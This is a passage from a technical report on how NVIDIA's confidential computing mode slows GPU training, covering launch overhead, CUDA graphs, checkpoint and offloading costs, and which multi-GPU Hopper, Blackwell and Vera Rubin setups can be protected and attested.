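| Delay fully exposed | 0.62 s, factor 1.24 | 14.12 s, factor 1.009 |
| Delay fully hidden | 0.5 s, factor 1.00 | 14 s, factor 1.00 |

In the exposed case, the short step loses 19% of its throughput and the long one less than 1%.

The GPU's work can realistically hide the launch delay in both steps. At 15.7 µs per launch, the CPU needs 0.157 seconds to issue all 10,000 kernels. The average kernel runs for 50 µs in the short step and 1.4 ms in the long one, so the CPU issues kernels faster than the GPU finishes them. This holds even at 31 µs per launch, when issuing them all takes 0.31 seconds. With launches at 15.7 µs, the delay would start to show once the average kernel ran for less than 15.7 µs.

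Real programs have less room to absorb the delay than this, because the CPU does more than issue launches. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) reports 100 to 300 µs of software overhead per launch for kernels written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU code. If a program issued all 10,000 launches through Triton, the CPU would be busy for at least a second. The GPU would already be waiting for the CPU without confidential mode, so confidential mode would add the full 0.12 seconds, lengthening a one-second step to 1.12 seconds.

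The CPU also loses its lead over the GPU whenever it waits for a result, typically because a line of code reads the loss after every step to print it. The GPU runs out of queued work and can then start new work only as fast as the CPU launches it. Printing the loss every hundred steps avoids most of these pauses.

### Six image classifiers on one H100

Yang and colleagues provide the most detailed published test of batch size. They trained six convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image classifier: VGG16, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2, SqueezeNet, Attention-92 and Inception-v4. Each trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The team used batches of 64, 512 and 1,024 images and reports these results for the smallest and largest:

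| Batch size and number format | Throughput | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 64, FP32 | 24% lower on average, up to 36% | 31% longer on average, up to 53% |
| 1,024, FP32 | 7.3% lower on average | 6.7% longer on average |
| 64, mixed precision | 19.7% lower on average, up to 50% | 50.9% longer on average, up to 92% |
| 1,024, mixed precision | 11.8% higher on average, up to 40.8% | 7.8% shorter on average, up to 24.4% |
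| 1,024, FP16 | – | 27.7% shorter on average, up to 46.1% |

FP32 stores each number in 32 bits and FP16 in 16. Only the FP32 rows show how much confidential mode slows training, because they compare training with the mode on and off.

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so 200 epochs take about 156,000 steps at batch size 64 but only 9,800 at 1,024. The number of launches also falls about 16-fold. If each step took 16 times as long at the larger size and confidential mode still added the same delay per step, the 31% increase in training time would shrink to about 2%. The measured increase was 6.7%. One likely reason is that small batches leave much of the GPU idle, so a batch 16 times as large takes less than 16 times as long. Another is that each larger batch has more image data to copy.

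Copying speed can't explain most of the loss at batch size 64, however. A CIFAR image takes up about 12 KB in FP32. Even at 14,000 images per second, the top of the paper's throughput chart, the images total 172 MB/s, less than 6% of the copying speed the team measured for large transfers. Fixed overhead in each step, including launches and the set-up of each small copy, fits the pattern better.

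The averages at batch size 1,024 are slightly inconsistent, because a 7.3% loss of throughput should make training at least 7.9% longer, not 6.7%. The two measurements may cover different parts of the run. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with batch size 64.

The results are harder to interpret for mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits and keeps 32 bits where accuracy requires it. At batch size 64 it made confidential training slower, which Yang and colleagues attribute to extra work such as converting between formats. Conversions can also add launches, while the arithmetic between them takes less time, and both effects lower the kernel-to-launch ratio.

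The baseline for these figures is unclear. The paper's chart compares training times with unprotected FP32. According to the text, however, confidential mixed-precision training at batch size 1,024 was faster than unprotected mixed-precision training, which is implausible because confidential mode only adds work. If the chart is right, switching to 16-bit arithmetic saved more time than confidential mode added. An unprotected run could make the same switch, so the mixed-precision and FP16 figures don't show how much lower precision reduces the overhead of confidential mode.

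Yang and colleagues attribute FP16's gains to sending less data from the CPU to the GPU. But at the speeds above, halving the image data would save at most about 3% of the time. Faster arithmetic and less traffic within GPU memory probably account for most of the 27.7%.

All the confidential runs used the developer setting that keeps the GPU's performance counters on, and the paper doesn't compare this setting with the full mode. The CPU's fixed 2.1 GHz clock also slows launches, whether or not confidential mode is on. The results are good evidence that small batches lose more than large ones, but the loss on a production machine could be higher or lower than 24%.

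### CUDA graphs

CUDA graphs address this problem. *PyGraph* (2025), a paper on using them in PyTorch, explains that during a replay, the GPU starts each recorded kernel without help from the CPU. Recording takes time, but a training run can spread that time over thousands of steps.

Asad and Grunseid measured the benefit with a small program that imitates a language model producing one token. It has 36 layers and makes about 181 launches per step:

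| | Mode off | Mode on | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The graph cut step time by 59% in confidential mode but by only 5% outside it, where the CPU could already send work fast enough to keep the GPU busy. A graph that wasn't worth the trouble on an ordinary machine is therefore worth testing again in confidential mode.

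The test also shows that 12 µs per launch can be too low, since the 3,714 µs difference averages about 20 µs over 181 launches. At that rate, the exposed delay in the 10,000-launch example would be 0.2 seconds instead of 0.12, and the half-second step would have a slowdown factor of 1.41.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a test on a B300 that ran 96,000 matrix multiplications as a single graph. The run took 7.038 seconds with confidential mode on and 7.029 with it off, a difference of 0.12%. Each multiplication ran for about 73 µs, which is long enough to hide the time a separate launch would take even without the graph, so the result mainly confirms that the GPU computes at full speed once it has its instructions.

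Training programs often can't record a whole step. A graph repeats exactly the same kernels, with the same sizes and the same memory addresses. That suits the encrypted calculations in *Theodosian*, where one operation makes 1,543 launches that never depend on the data. Training is less regular:

- Texts vary in length, which changes the size of the calculations. The program can pad them all to one length, which wastes arithmetic, or record a graph for each length, which takes up GPU memory.
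- In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, the number of tokens that each subnetwork receives is known only once the step is under way.
- Training in FP16 usually includes a check for gradients that have become too large to represent. In PyTorch's standard version, the CPU waits for the answer and skips the update if the check fails. A recording can't include such a wait.

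Programmers therefore often record only the forward and backward passes and launch the rest normally, or split the step into several graphs. This recovers only part of the loss. The inference program vLLM splits its graphs at every attention layer, which Asad and Grunseid estimate leaves about 185 submissions per step. In their test on one B200, vLLM's slowdown factor was 1.50 with these partial graphs and 1.94 without graphs.

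Yin and Wang dispute that launches are the main problem in vLLM. In their tests on a B300, tasks launched one by one slowed down no more with confidential computing on than with it off. They traced nearly all of a 26% throughput loss to small copies from CPU to GPU. Each step made about six of these copies, and each copy took 1,389 µs instead of 32 µs. Both findings may be right, since Yin and Wang served 128 requests at once, while Asad and Grunseid's test used a batch of eight. Larger batches make kernels run longer, which hides the time spent on launches but not the time spent on a copy that blocks the CPU.

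Copying small arrays from the CPU to the GPU could also slow training. One such copy adds as much delay as about 110 kernel launches at 12 µs each. Code that builds small arrays on the CPU during every step, such as masks or lists of positions, can avoid these copies by creating the arrays on the GPU. A CUDA graph doesn't remove the delay if the copies remain outside it.

### Kernel fusion and larger batches

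Kernel fusion, done by hand or with a compiler, combines several small kernels into one. The optimizer is a good place to start. A model with 8 billion weights in 32 layers typically stores them in about 290 separate arrays. If the Adam optimizer ran ten small kernels on each array, it would need 2,900 launches per step. At 12 µs each, those launches would add about 35 ms. A fused version that handles many arrays at a time needs far fewer launches.

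Yang and colleagues fused more and more kernels while keeping the total kernel time constant, and found that a single launch was not the fastest arrangement. The first launch of a new kernel is slow, and a program with only a few launches has little chance to spread that extra time over later ones. This matters much less in a long training run, which reuses its kernels in every step.

Larger batches give each launch more work without changing the number of launches. NVIDIA recommends them for inference, and larger models have a similar effect. Verma and Drean found an 8% throughput overhead when running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H200, but 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one. In training, GPU memory limits the batch size, and a much larger batch can change how well the model learns, so the learning rate may need retuning.

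Gradient accumulation, a common way around the memory limit, does little to reduce the number of launches. It splits a large batch into smaller ones, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once at the end. A batch of 1,024 images processed as 16 groups of 64 still needs 16 forward and backward passes, each with its own launches. Only the optimizer runs less often. When memory allows, it is better to process more examples in each pass.

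## What do checkpoints and offloaded optimizer state cost?

An ordinary training step sends very little data between CPU and GPU, but saving a checkpoint sends most of what the GPU holds. For full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion weights, confidential mode would add roughly 10 to 33 seconds to each save. That hardly matters if the program saves once an hour. Keeping optimizer state in CPU memory slows training far more, because data then cross the protected CPU-GPU link in every step.

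Nobody appears to have published checkpoint timings in confidential mode, so the checkpoint times below are calculated from measured copying speeds. The only direct measurement of training with offloaded data is for LoRA fine-tuning.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint lets a run continue after a crash. The weights alone aren't enough for this, because Adam also relies on its running averages. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on making checkpoints smaller, warns that training can resume with large spikes or noisy updates if they are missing. Mixed-precision training also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. For 70 billion weights, that adds up to 980 GB:

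| Part | Bytes per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 GB for a model of this size because it leaves out the 16-bit weights, which a program can recreate by rounding the master copy.

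If eight GPUs share the state equally, each holds 122.5 GB. The data reach the confidential virtual machine through the bounce buffer, and the user's software then encrypts them again for storage. At 13.9 GB/s per core, encrypting all eight shares again would take about 70 seconds of one core's time. Unlike the encryption on the link to the GPU, this work can be divided among many cores.

### Copying 980 GB

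Asad and Grunseid write that the slow link only matters when a program loads its data, since weights then stay on the GPU. That is true of inference, but a training program also has to copy its state back out. In their tests, copies from GPU to CPU ran at 10.7 GB/s with one thread and 9.8 GB/s with sixteen, so 10 GB/s is a fair estimate. The table also uses their lower figure of 3.5 GB/s and their unprotected speed of 51.6 GB/s, both measured in the other direction. For comparison, it includes a rank-16 LoRA adapter for the same model, which has about 207 million weights and takes up 0.41 GB:

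| Speed per GPU | Full state, eight GPUs at once | LoRA adapter, one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s, unprotected | 2.4 s | 0.01 s |
| 10 GB/s, confidential | 12.3 s | 0.04 s |
| 3.5 GB/s, confidential | 35 s | 0.12 s |

The adapter's checkpoint, including its optimizer state, is about 2.9 GB and takes less than a second to copy at any of these speeds.

How much the full copy slows the run depends on how often the program saves. These figures assume that training stops during the copy:

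| Time between checkpoints | Added time at 10 GB/s | Added time at 3.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| 1 hour | 0.27% | 0.91% |
| 3.9 hours (1,000 steps of 14 seconds) | 0.07% | 0.23% |

Slower saves also change how often it makes sense to save. A common rule, published by John Young in 1974, balances the time spent saving against the work lost in a crash:

best interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

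If the machine fails every 15 hours on average, the best interval between checkpoints is about 8 minutes with unprotected saves, 19 minutes at 10 GB/s and 32 minutes at 3.5 GB/s. The loss from saves and repeated work rises from 0.9% with unprotected saves to 2.1% at 10 GB/s or 3.6% at 3.5 GB/s. A single machine usually fails less often, so the difference is smaller.

These times also assume that all eight GPUs copy at once. If a program gathered the whole state on the CPU through one GPU's session, the copy would take 98 to 280 seconds. Saving a separate shard from each GPU therefore matters more in confidential mode.

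Restoring a checkpoint sends the data back along the same path. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* that loading language models with 7 or 8 billion weights onto an H100 took significantly longer in confidential mode. They tested inference with frequent switches between models. A training run normally loads its state once at the start and again after a crash, so slow loading affects it less.

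### Storage is often slower

In many systems, writing the checkpoint to storage takes longer than copying it off the GPUs. Eight GPUs deliver 80 GB/s at 10 GB/s each, and 28 GB/s even at 3.5 GB/s each. *LayerCheck* (2026), a paper on checkpoints for fine-tuning, used an eight-GPU server with a single 25 GB/s (200 Gb/s) network connection. Sending 980 GB through that connection would take at least 39 seconds, slightly longer than the slowest GPU copy in the table.

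*FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with a Qwen model, reports that saving a checkpoint to a local drive took about 70 seconds. Exporting a separate copy of the weights in the same step took another 236 seconds. Storage this slow would hide most of the delay from confidential mode if the program writes to the drive while it is still copying data from the GPU. If the program finishes copying before it starts writing, the delay adds to the total time.

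The second encryption and the extra bounce buffer for disks and networks may also slow storage. Anyone planning a run should time a complete save, including the write to storage.

### What asynchronous checkpointing hides

Asynchronous checkpointing lets training continue while the data go to storage. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the conventional method, in which the program sets aside CPU memory, copies the state into it and then writes it to storage in the background. Training waits for the copy but not for the write. *ZOCheck* (2026) likewise found that its asynchronous baseline blocked the GPU during the copy to the CPU.

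The conventional method therefore lets training continue during the write to storage, but training still stops for the copy from the GPU, which confidential mode slows down. In the 70-billion-weight example, training would stop for 12 to 35 seconds instead of 2.4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a blocking time of under one second for an asynchronous save of a model this size. A conventional save can't achieve that in confidential mode, because the copy alone takes longer.

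DataStates-LLM overlaps the copy itself with the next training step. This works because the weights and optimizer state don't change during the forward and backward passes, so only the update has to wait for the copy to finish. A 12-second copy would almost fit inside a 14-second step, but a 35-second copy would delay the update by about 20 seconds.

*GoCkpt* (2025) spreads the checkpoint copy over several steps. The parts then come from different steps, so the program also copies the gradients for the earlier parts, and the CPU uses them to bring every part up to the same step. With three steps and two-byte gradients, this raises the traffic per GPU from 122.5 to 140 GB. At 3.5 GB/s, the copy takes 40 seconds, which just fits into three 14-second steps.

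Confidential mode can prevent this overlap, however, because copy requests can block the program. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a request to copy 32 MB to an H100 returned control to the program after 1.4 µs without confidential mode and after 5,252 µs with it. It reports similar behaviour for copies from the GPU. As with data loading, the remedy is to make the copies from a separate thread.

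### Offloading the optimizer

The full training state often doesn't fit in GPU memory. With two-byte gradients, an 8-billion-weight model needs 128 GB before counting intermediate results, while a standard H100 has 80 GB. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) introduced the widely used method of keeping the master weights and Adam's averages in CPU memory and running the optimizer on the CPU. During the backward pass, the GPU sends its gradients to the CPU. The CPU then updates the weights and sends 16-bit copies back for the next step.

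The method minimizes this traffic but still moves four bytes per weight in every step, two in each direction. For the 70-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, that is 35 GB per GPU per step. Over 1,000 steps, offloading moves about 290 times as much data as saving one checkpoint.

For an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU, the traffic is 32 GB per step. With 32,768 tokens per step, the GPU computes for about 3.1 seconds. The table gives calculated step times, with the slowdown factor in brackets:

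| Copying speed | No overlap | Gradients copied during the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s, unprotected | 3.8 s | 3.5 s |
| 10 GB/s, confidential | 6.3 s (1.69) | 4.7 s (1.37) |
| 3.5 GB/s, confidential | 12.3 s (3.26) | 10.2 s (2.95) |

The calculation leaves out the time the CPU needs for the Adam update. Including it would make every step longer and the slowdown factors somewhat smaller.

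A larger batch helps a lot because the traffic depends on the number of weights, not the number of tokens. With four times as many tokens per step, the factor of 1.37 falls to 1.10. Other forms of offloading move more data. ZeRO-Infinity, a later system, can also keep the weights in CPU memory or on disk, and some training libraries offload each layer's intermediate results.

### PipeLLM and offloaded LoRA

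Tan and colleagues measured the effect of offloading directly by using LoRA to fine-tune OPT-13B and OPT-30B, two language models from Meta, on one H100 with 80 GB of memory. The program kept the frozen weights in CPU memory and moved them to the GPU when needed. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.0% for OPT-13B and 36.2% for OPT-30B, or slowdown factors of 1.16 and 1.57.

The team chose the largest batch size to force the program to swap data. OPT-13B's weights take up only about 26 GB, so they could have stayed on the GPU with a smaller batch. The results apply when GPU memory is short, which most LoRA runs on a GPU of this size can avoid.

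PipeLLM, the team's own software, reduces the performance loss by encrypting weights before the GPU needs them. This works with LoRA because the frozen weights never change and the program goes through the layers in a regular order. PipeLLM detects this order and uses several CPU threads to encrypt the next layers while the GPU is still computing.

This is difficult because each encrypted message is valid for only one value of the cipher's counter, and every small transfer in between moves the counter forward. PipeLLM predicts a value slightly too high, then sends one-byte dummy messages until the counter reaches it. If the counter has already passed the predicted value, PipeLLM has to encrypt the data again. It also write-protects the original weights in CPU memory, so it detects if the program changes them and never sends an outdated copy.

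With PipeLLM, throughput fell by less than 19.6% in all the tests with offloaded weights, including fine-tuning, which is a slowdown factor of at most 1.24. Tan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining loss to a ceiling of about 40 GB/s on copies to the GPU, which persisted even without the encryption delay. The dummy messages also weaken security slightly, because an operator who sees them can tell that the program is swapping data.

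These results don't apply to ZeRO-Offload. There the CPU changes every weight in every step, so PipeLLM couldn't encrypt the weights until the update was done. The CPU also has to decrypt the gradients before it can use them. Encrypting on several threads could still help, but nobody appears to have tested it with an offloaded optimizer.

### Paged optimizers and unified memory

Paged optimizers, popular for fine-tuning on a single GPU, move data only when GPU memory runs out. They keep Adam's averages in unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU on demand. Without confidential mode, the driver takes about 20 to 50 µs to handle each page request, according to earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite. Confidential mode adds encryption time to this delay.

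Yang and colleagues found that GPU functions using unified memory in confidential mode took 188.87 times as long on average as they did without either feature. That ratio ranged from 1.08 for one program to more than 164,000 for another. With unified memory alone, the functions took 5.29 times as long, so confidential mode accounts for the remaining factor of about 36.

The average comes from general GPU benchmarks, such as matrix calculations and convolutions. None of them trained a language model, so the average doesn't mean that training with a paged optimizer takes 189 times as long. Many of the benchmarks run only briefly, so moving their data can take far longer than the calculation. In training, if a paged optimizer fits in GPU memory, few pages should need to move after the first step, and the forward and backward passes don't use the optimizer's data.

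The result suggests that a training run could slow down sharply once it starts paging. If 10 GB of optimizer state has to move to the GPU and back in every step, the transfers take 0.4 seconds at 51.6 GB/s and 2 seconds at 10 GB/s. They take about 11 seconds if the driver moves the data in 64 KB pieces, for which Asad and Grunseid measured 1.86 GB/s. These estimates are rough, since the driver groups pages together and nobody has published a test of a paged optimizer in confidential mode.

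Making the state fit on the GPU is usually better, either by renting one with more memory or by storing the state in fewer bits. *FlashOptim* (2026) stores Adam's averages as 8-bit numbers and splits the master weights into smaller parts. It cut peak GPU memory by 36% when fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model, with no practical slowdown of the optimizer. Offloading may be a reasonable alternative on an ordinary machine, but in confidential mode, methods like this have the advantage that they add no traffic to the encrypted link.

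## Which multi-GPU training runs can current hardware protect?

A program can split training state across several GPUs instead of moving it to CPU memory. As of late 2026, NVIDIA supports this in confidential mode for up to eight GPUs in one machine. On Hopper machines, data travel between the GPUs unencrypted, so someone who tapped the wires could read them. Blackwell machines encrypt those links. Cloud providers have started renting out racks with 72 of NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing for the whole rack, but there seem to be no published results from a training run that uses it.

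### What travels between GPUs

Plaintext is safe only inside a GPU's package, and splitting a model across several GPUs sends data outside the package. The GPUs exchange gradients and may also exchange activations, the intermediate results of each layer. Both depend on the training data and can reveal parts of it. Sharded data parallelism also sends weights, so an attacker who read all the links during one forward pass could copy the whole model.

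On the HGX board in NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers, NVLink wires connect each GPU to the others through NVSwitch chips. An attacker could tap these wires or reprogram the switches to misroute data, so a confidential design has to address both threats.

### One GPU per confidential virtual machine

The simplest solution is to avoid traffic between GPUs by having the host assign one whole GPU to each confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA supports this on the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000, and Yin and Wang also ran a single B300 this way. One server can host several such virtual machines, but NVIDIA doesn't support direct communication between their GPUs.

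An attacker probing the PCIe bus would find encrypted data and some readable metadata. The run depends only on the CPU, the virtual machine and the GPU, and the user can attest all three.

GPU memory limits the size of the model that can be trained. Full fine-tuning with Adam takes about 16 bytes per weight, before counting activations, so an H100 with 80 GB can hold the training state of a model with at most 5 billion weights. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on a B200, enough for about 11 billion weights. Confidential mode reserves only 0.7 GB of that. LoRA needs about two bytes for each frozen weight, so the same GPU can fine-tune models up to eight times as large.

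### Eight Hopper GPUs under Protected PCIe

Protected PCIe extends confidential computing to a whole Hopper server. The host assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to one confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur list only air-cooled HGX systems with eight GPUs and four switches as supported, so a user can't rent two or four Hopper GPUs in this mode.

The links between the GPUs are unencrypted, so isolation protects them instead. No other customer shares the switches, and the host has handed control of them to the virtual machine. Before sending any data, the user can use attestation to check that all twelve chips, both GPUs and switches, are genuine and in the right mode.

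This stops an operator who attacks through software, but not one who taps the wires. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply confirms that a physical attack could expose NVLink traffic. It lists three practical obstacles:

- NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can record and decode its signals may be hard to get.
- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach a probe.
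- The probe might disturb the signal enough to slow the machine or corrupt data, which the user might notice.

These obstacles make an attack harder, but they protect data less well than encryption would. In 2025, researchers spent under $1,000 to build a device that reads DDR5 memory traffic, although DDR5 is an open standard and NVLink isn't. The reply describes the design as an explicit tradeoff between performance and security, and NVIDIA likewise says that it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The lack of encryption matters little to users who mainly worry about a compromised hypervisor, but those training a model valuable enough to justify a laboratory attack have more reason to choose Blackwell.

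NVIDIA's driver release notes from August 2025 list further restrictions that affect training programs:

- NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs, is the only supported one. Custom communication code may not work.
- GPUs can communicate directly only over NVLink, not over PCIe.
- CUDA's mechanism for sharing GPU memory between separate processes doesn't work, and neither do NVIDIA's profiling tools.
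- The driver can't replace its encryption keys during a run. If a transfer channel uses up its counter values, the application crashes.

A training run is very unlikely to use up a counter, because each message uses one value and Nertney and Mandakolathur put the limit at 2⁹⁶ − 1, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The keys are a more realistic concern for long runs. They don't change, so an attacker can record more and more data encrypted with the same key and try to break it. NVIDIA leaves users to judge that risk from published research. Users can get new keys only by restarting the virtual machine, so a run that lasts weeks may need planned restarts from checkpoints.

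Companies already use this mode for large models. Verma and Drean of Tinfoil fine-tuned a 31-billion-parameter model on eight H200s. Tinfoil also measured overhead on multi-GPU Hopper systems while working with Workshop Labs on post-training Kimi K2-Thinking.

### Blackwell and encrypted NVLink

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for their NVLink connections. The sending GPU encrypts the data before it leaves its package, and the receiving GPU decrypts it inside its own. The switches only forward ciphertext, so the user doesn't have to trust them with the contents. Someone who tapped the board could still see when the GPUs communicate and how much they send, which might reveal how the program splits up the model.

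NVIDIA says that HGX B200 and B300 machines support up to eight GPUs in confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper presented this feature in August 2025, but that month's driver release allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine, a limit NVIDIA called temporary. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink was missing from a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. A later post in the thread confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver version 590. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had trained models on eight Blackwell GPUs with version 595, as had Verma and Drean.

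The number of GPUs a customer can get also depends on the provider's software. NVIDIA's Confidential Containers Reference Architecture is a validated setup for running confidential workloads under Kubernetes. Its *Release Notes* list the B200 with one or several GPUs, but when several are used, all the GPUs on the host must go to a single virtual machine. Tests on a B300 machine have shown that the hardware is more flexible.

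### Phala's tests on a B300 machine

Yin and Wang, of the company Phala, tested whether several customers could share one B300 machine, each with a separate confidential virtual machine. The machine's GPUs connect through two switch chips. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, a program on the host, divides the GPUs into partitions of one, two, four or eight, so a customer who needs three has to take four. Turning a partition on or off takes 10 to 20 seconds.

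In a two-GPU partition, the GPUs copied data directly to each other at 510 GB/s from inside the confidential virtual machine, about 45 times the speed the team measured between CPU and GPU on the same machine. The fast links therefore work in confidential mode, but the team didn't repeat the copy with the mode off, so the test doesn't show how much encryption slows them.

With NVLink off, NCCL fell back to ordinary network software and transferred only about 10 MB/s. At that speed, exchanging gradients for an 8-billion-weight model across eight GPUs would take about 47 minutes per step, because each GPU sends 28 GB. Anyone starting a multi-GPU confidential run should therefore first check that NVLink is active.

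Yin and Wang also ran two virtual machines with two GPUs each at the same time. Each machine could detect only its own GPUs, and neither could detect the host's management interfaces. This is good evidence that partitioning works as intended, though the team didn't try to break the isolation. They also started two virtual machines with four GPUs each. The GPUs passed attestation, but software problems kept the team from running programs on them. A bug in Fabric Manager blocked the eight-GPU test.

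Other work fills part of this gap. Verma and Drean fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight B300s in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid ran all-reduces on four B200s. Yin and Wang's B300 results all come from single runs during a limited period of access to the machine, but that matters little when judging only whether a configuration works.

### The gap in attesting the fabric

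The user of a B300 partition can attest the confidential virtual machine and the GPUs, and can check from inside the virtual machine that the NVLink connections are healthy. The host controls which version of Fabric Manager runs, how it is configured, and which routing tables are loaded into the switches. According to Yin and Wang, the user can't verify any of these.

The B300 encrypts the data on the wires, while Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves it in plaintext. However, B300 users have to trust the routing, whereas Protected PCIe lets them attest the switches.

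Encryption should prevent most of the harm that a malicious operator could do through routing. If a switch sent data to the wrong GPU, that GPU couldn't read it without the right key. The operator could still stop the traffic, but confidential mode isn't meant to prevent that. It is unclear how the GPUs agree on their keys and whether Fabric Manager can influence which GPUs take part. One user in the forum thread on Blackwell's encryption found no public documentation of the design, so outsiders can't easily check this.

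Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that users can attest. Until then, a customer with strict requirements has a reason to rent all eight GPUs, because no other tenant would be on the board to receive misrouted data, although the host would still control the switches.

### Why encrypted switches can't add up gradients

Without confidential mode, NVSwitch chips can do part of an all-reduce. Suppose eight GPUs each hold 16 GB of gradients, as in the 8-billion-weight example. Each GPU requests the totals for a different eighth of the gradients from the switches, which fetch the values from all eight GPUs, add them and return only the result. The GPU then sends its 2 GB of totals once, and the switches copy them to every GPU (multicast). Each GPU sends about 18 GB in total.

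A switch that receives only ciphertext can't do the addition. AES-GCM XORs the data with a random-looking mask, and adding two masked numbers and then removing the masks doesn't generally give the sum of the original numbers. For example, masking 3 with 6 gives 5, and masking 5 with 9 gives 12. These add up to 17, and removing both masks from 17 gives 30 instead of 8. The receiving GPU would also reject the result, because the switch can't produce a valid authentication tag without the key. Giving the switches the keys would solve both problems, but the user would then have to trust the switches again.

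A switch can copy ciphertext without decrypting it, but every receiver would need the same key and a matching counter to read the copy. If each pair of GPUs has its own key, as is common for encrypted links, other GPUs can't decrypt a copy of a message meant for one GPU.

Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks multicast on their B200s, but they don't say why. Without multicast, the GPUs have to exchange data directly. In the example, each GPU sends seven eighths of its gradients, or 14 GB, to the GPUs that add them up. It then adds up the gradients it receives and sends the 2 GB result to each of the seven others, for another 14 GB. The total of 28 GB is 56% more than with help from the switches. This slows training only if the exchange takes longer than the computation that could run at the same time.

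A benchmark measures this slowdown only if its unprotected baseline used multicast. NVIDIA ran the unprotected baseline for its B300 inference benchmark without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs partly through multicast. The small losses NVIDIA reports may therefore not include this slowdown.

Protected PCIe also lacks the multicast functions, but encryption doesn't explain why. Its switches are trusted and handle plaintext, so they could add the gradients. NVIDIA's release notes list the functions as unsupported without giving a reason.

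### Vera Rubin racks

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one rack through NVLink. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack's CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections, with encryption on every bus. NVIDIA makes similar claims on its product page, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same performance as without encryption.

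Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks have shipped. CoreWeave made them available in its cloud by October 2026 (Patrizio, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, 2026), and Amazon followed on December 1 (Buck, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, 2026). Google planned to offer them in Europe in November (ServerNews, *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*, 2026).

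A provider that rents out Vera Rubin racks must also offer confidential virtual machines and attestation for them before customers can use them in confidential mode. Hopper and Blackwell systems rely on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to protect the CPU side. Vera CPUs have neither, so the racks need a different mechanism and new software. The first general release of NVIDIA's reference architecture covers Hopper and Blackwell GPUs but not Rubin. On Blackwell, working multi-GPU support arrived after NVIDIA described it in its white paper, and the same could happen with Rubin.

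Similarly, NVIDIA lists KVM and Microsoft's Azure Hyper-V as hypervisors that can run Protected PCIe on eight-GPU machines, but the list doesn't show which cloud regions or machine types offer it. Before planning a run, a customer should ask the provider for an attestation report from the exact machine type, covering every GPU and, on Hopper, every switch.

The table shows what each configuration allows. The model sizes are calculated upper limits for full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per weight. They leave no room for activations, so practical limits are lower unless the program offloads data or stores the optimizer state in fewer bits. Larger models need several machines, and none of these protections covers the network connections between them.

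| Configuration | GPUs per virtual machine | Links between GPUs | What the user can attest | Permitted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 or H200 | 1 | Not used | Virtual machine and GPU | Up to 5 or 9 billion weights |
| One RTX PRO 6000, B200 or B300 | 1 | Not used | Virtual machine and GPU | Up to 6, 11 or 18 billion weights |
| H100 or H200 with Protected PCIe | 8 | Plaintext; switches trusted | Virtual machine, GPUs and switches | Up to 40 or 70 billion weights |
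| B200 or B300 with NVLink encryption | Up to 8; Phala also tested partitions of 2 on a B300 | Encrypted; switches not trusted with the contents | Virtual machine and GPUs, but not the routing on a B300 | Up to 91 or 143 billion weights on eight GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to 72 announced | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Depends on software that the reference architecture's first release does not cover | Announced, but no published confidential training run |

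## What did the emulated study of encrypted gradient exchange show?

The largest published slowdowns for confidential training come from an emulation. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California encrypted all the gradients that GPUs exchanged during data-parallel training. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average as it did without encryption, and about 42 times as long in the worst case.

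The emulation ran encryption as software on the GPU's general-purpose cores. No NVIDIA product works this way. Blackwell GPUs have dedicated encryption circuits, and Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. The emulation's slowdown factors therefore don't apply to machines that people can rent. The study is still useful because it counts how often GPUs have to encrypt data and shows which models slow down most when each exchange takes longer.

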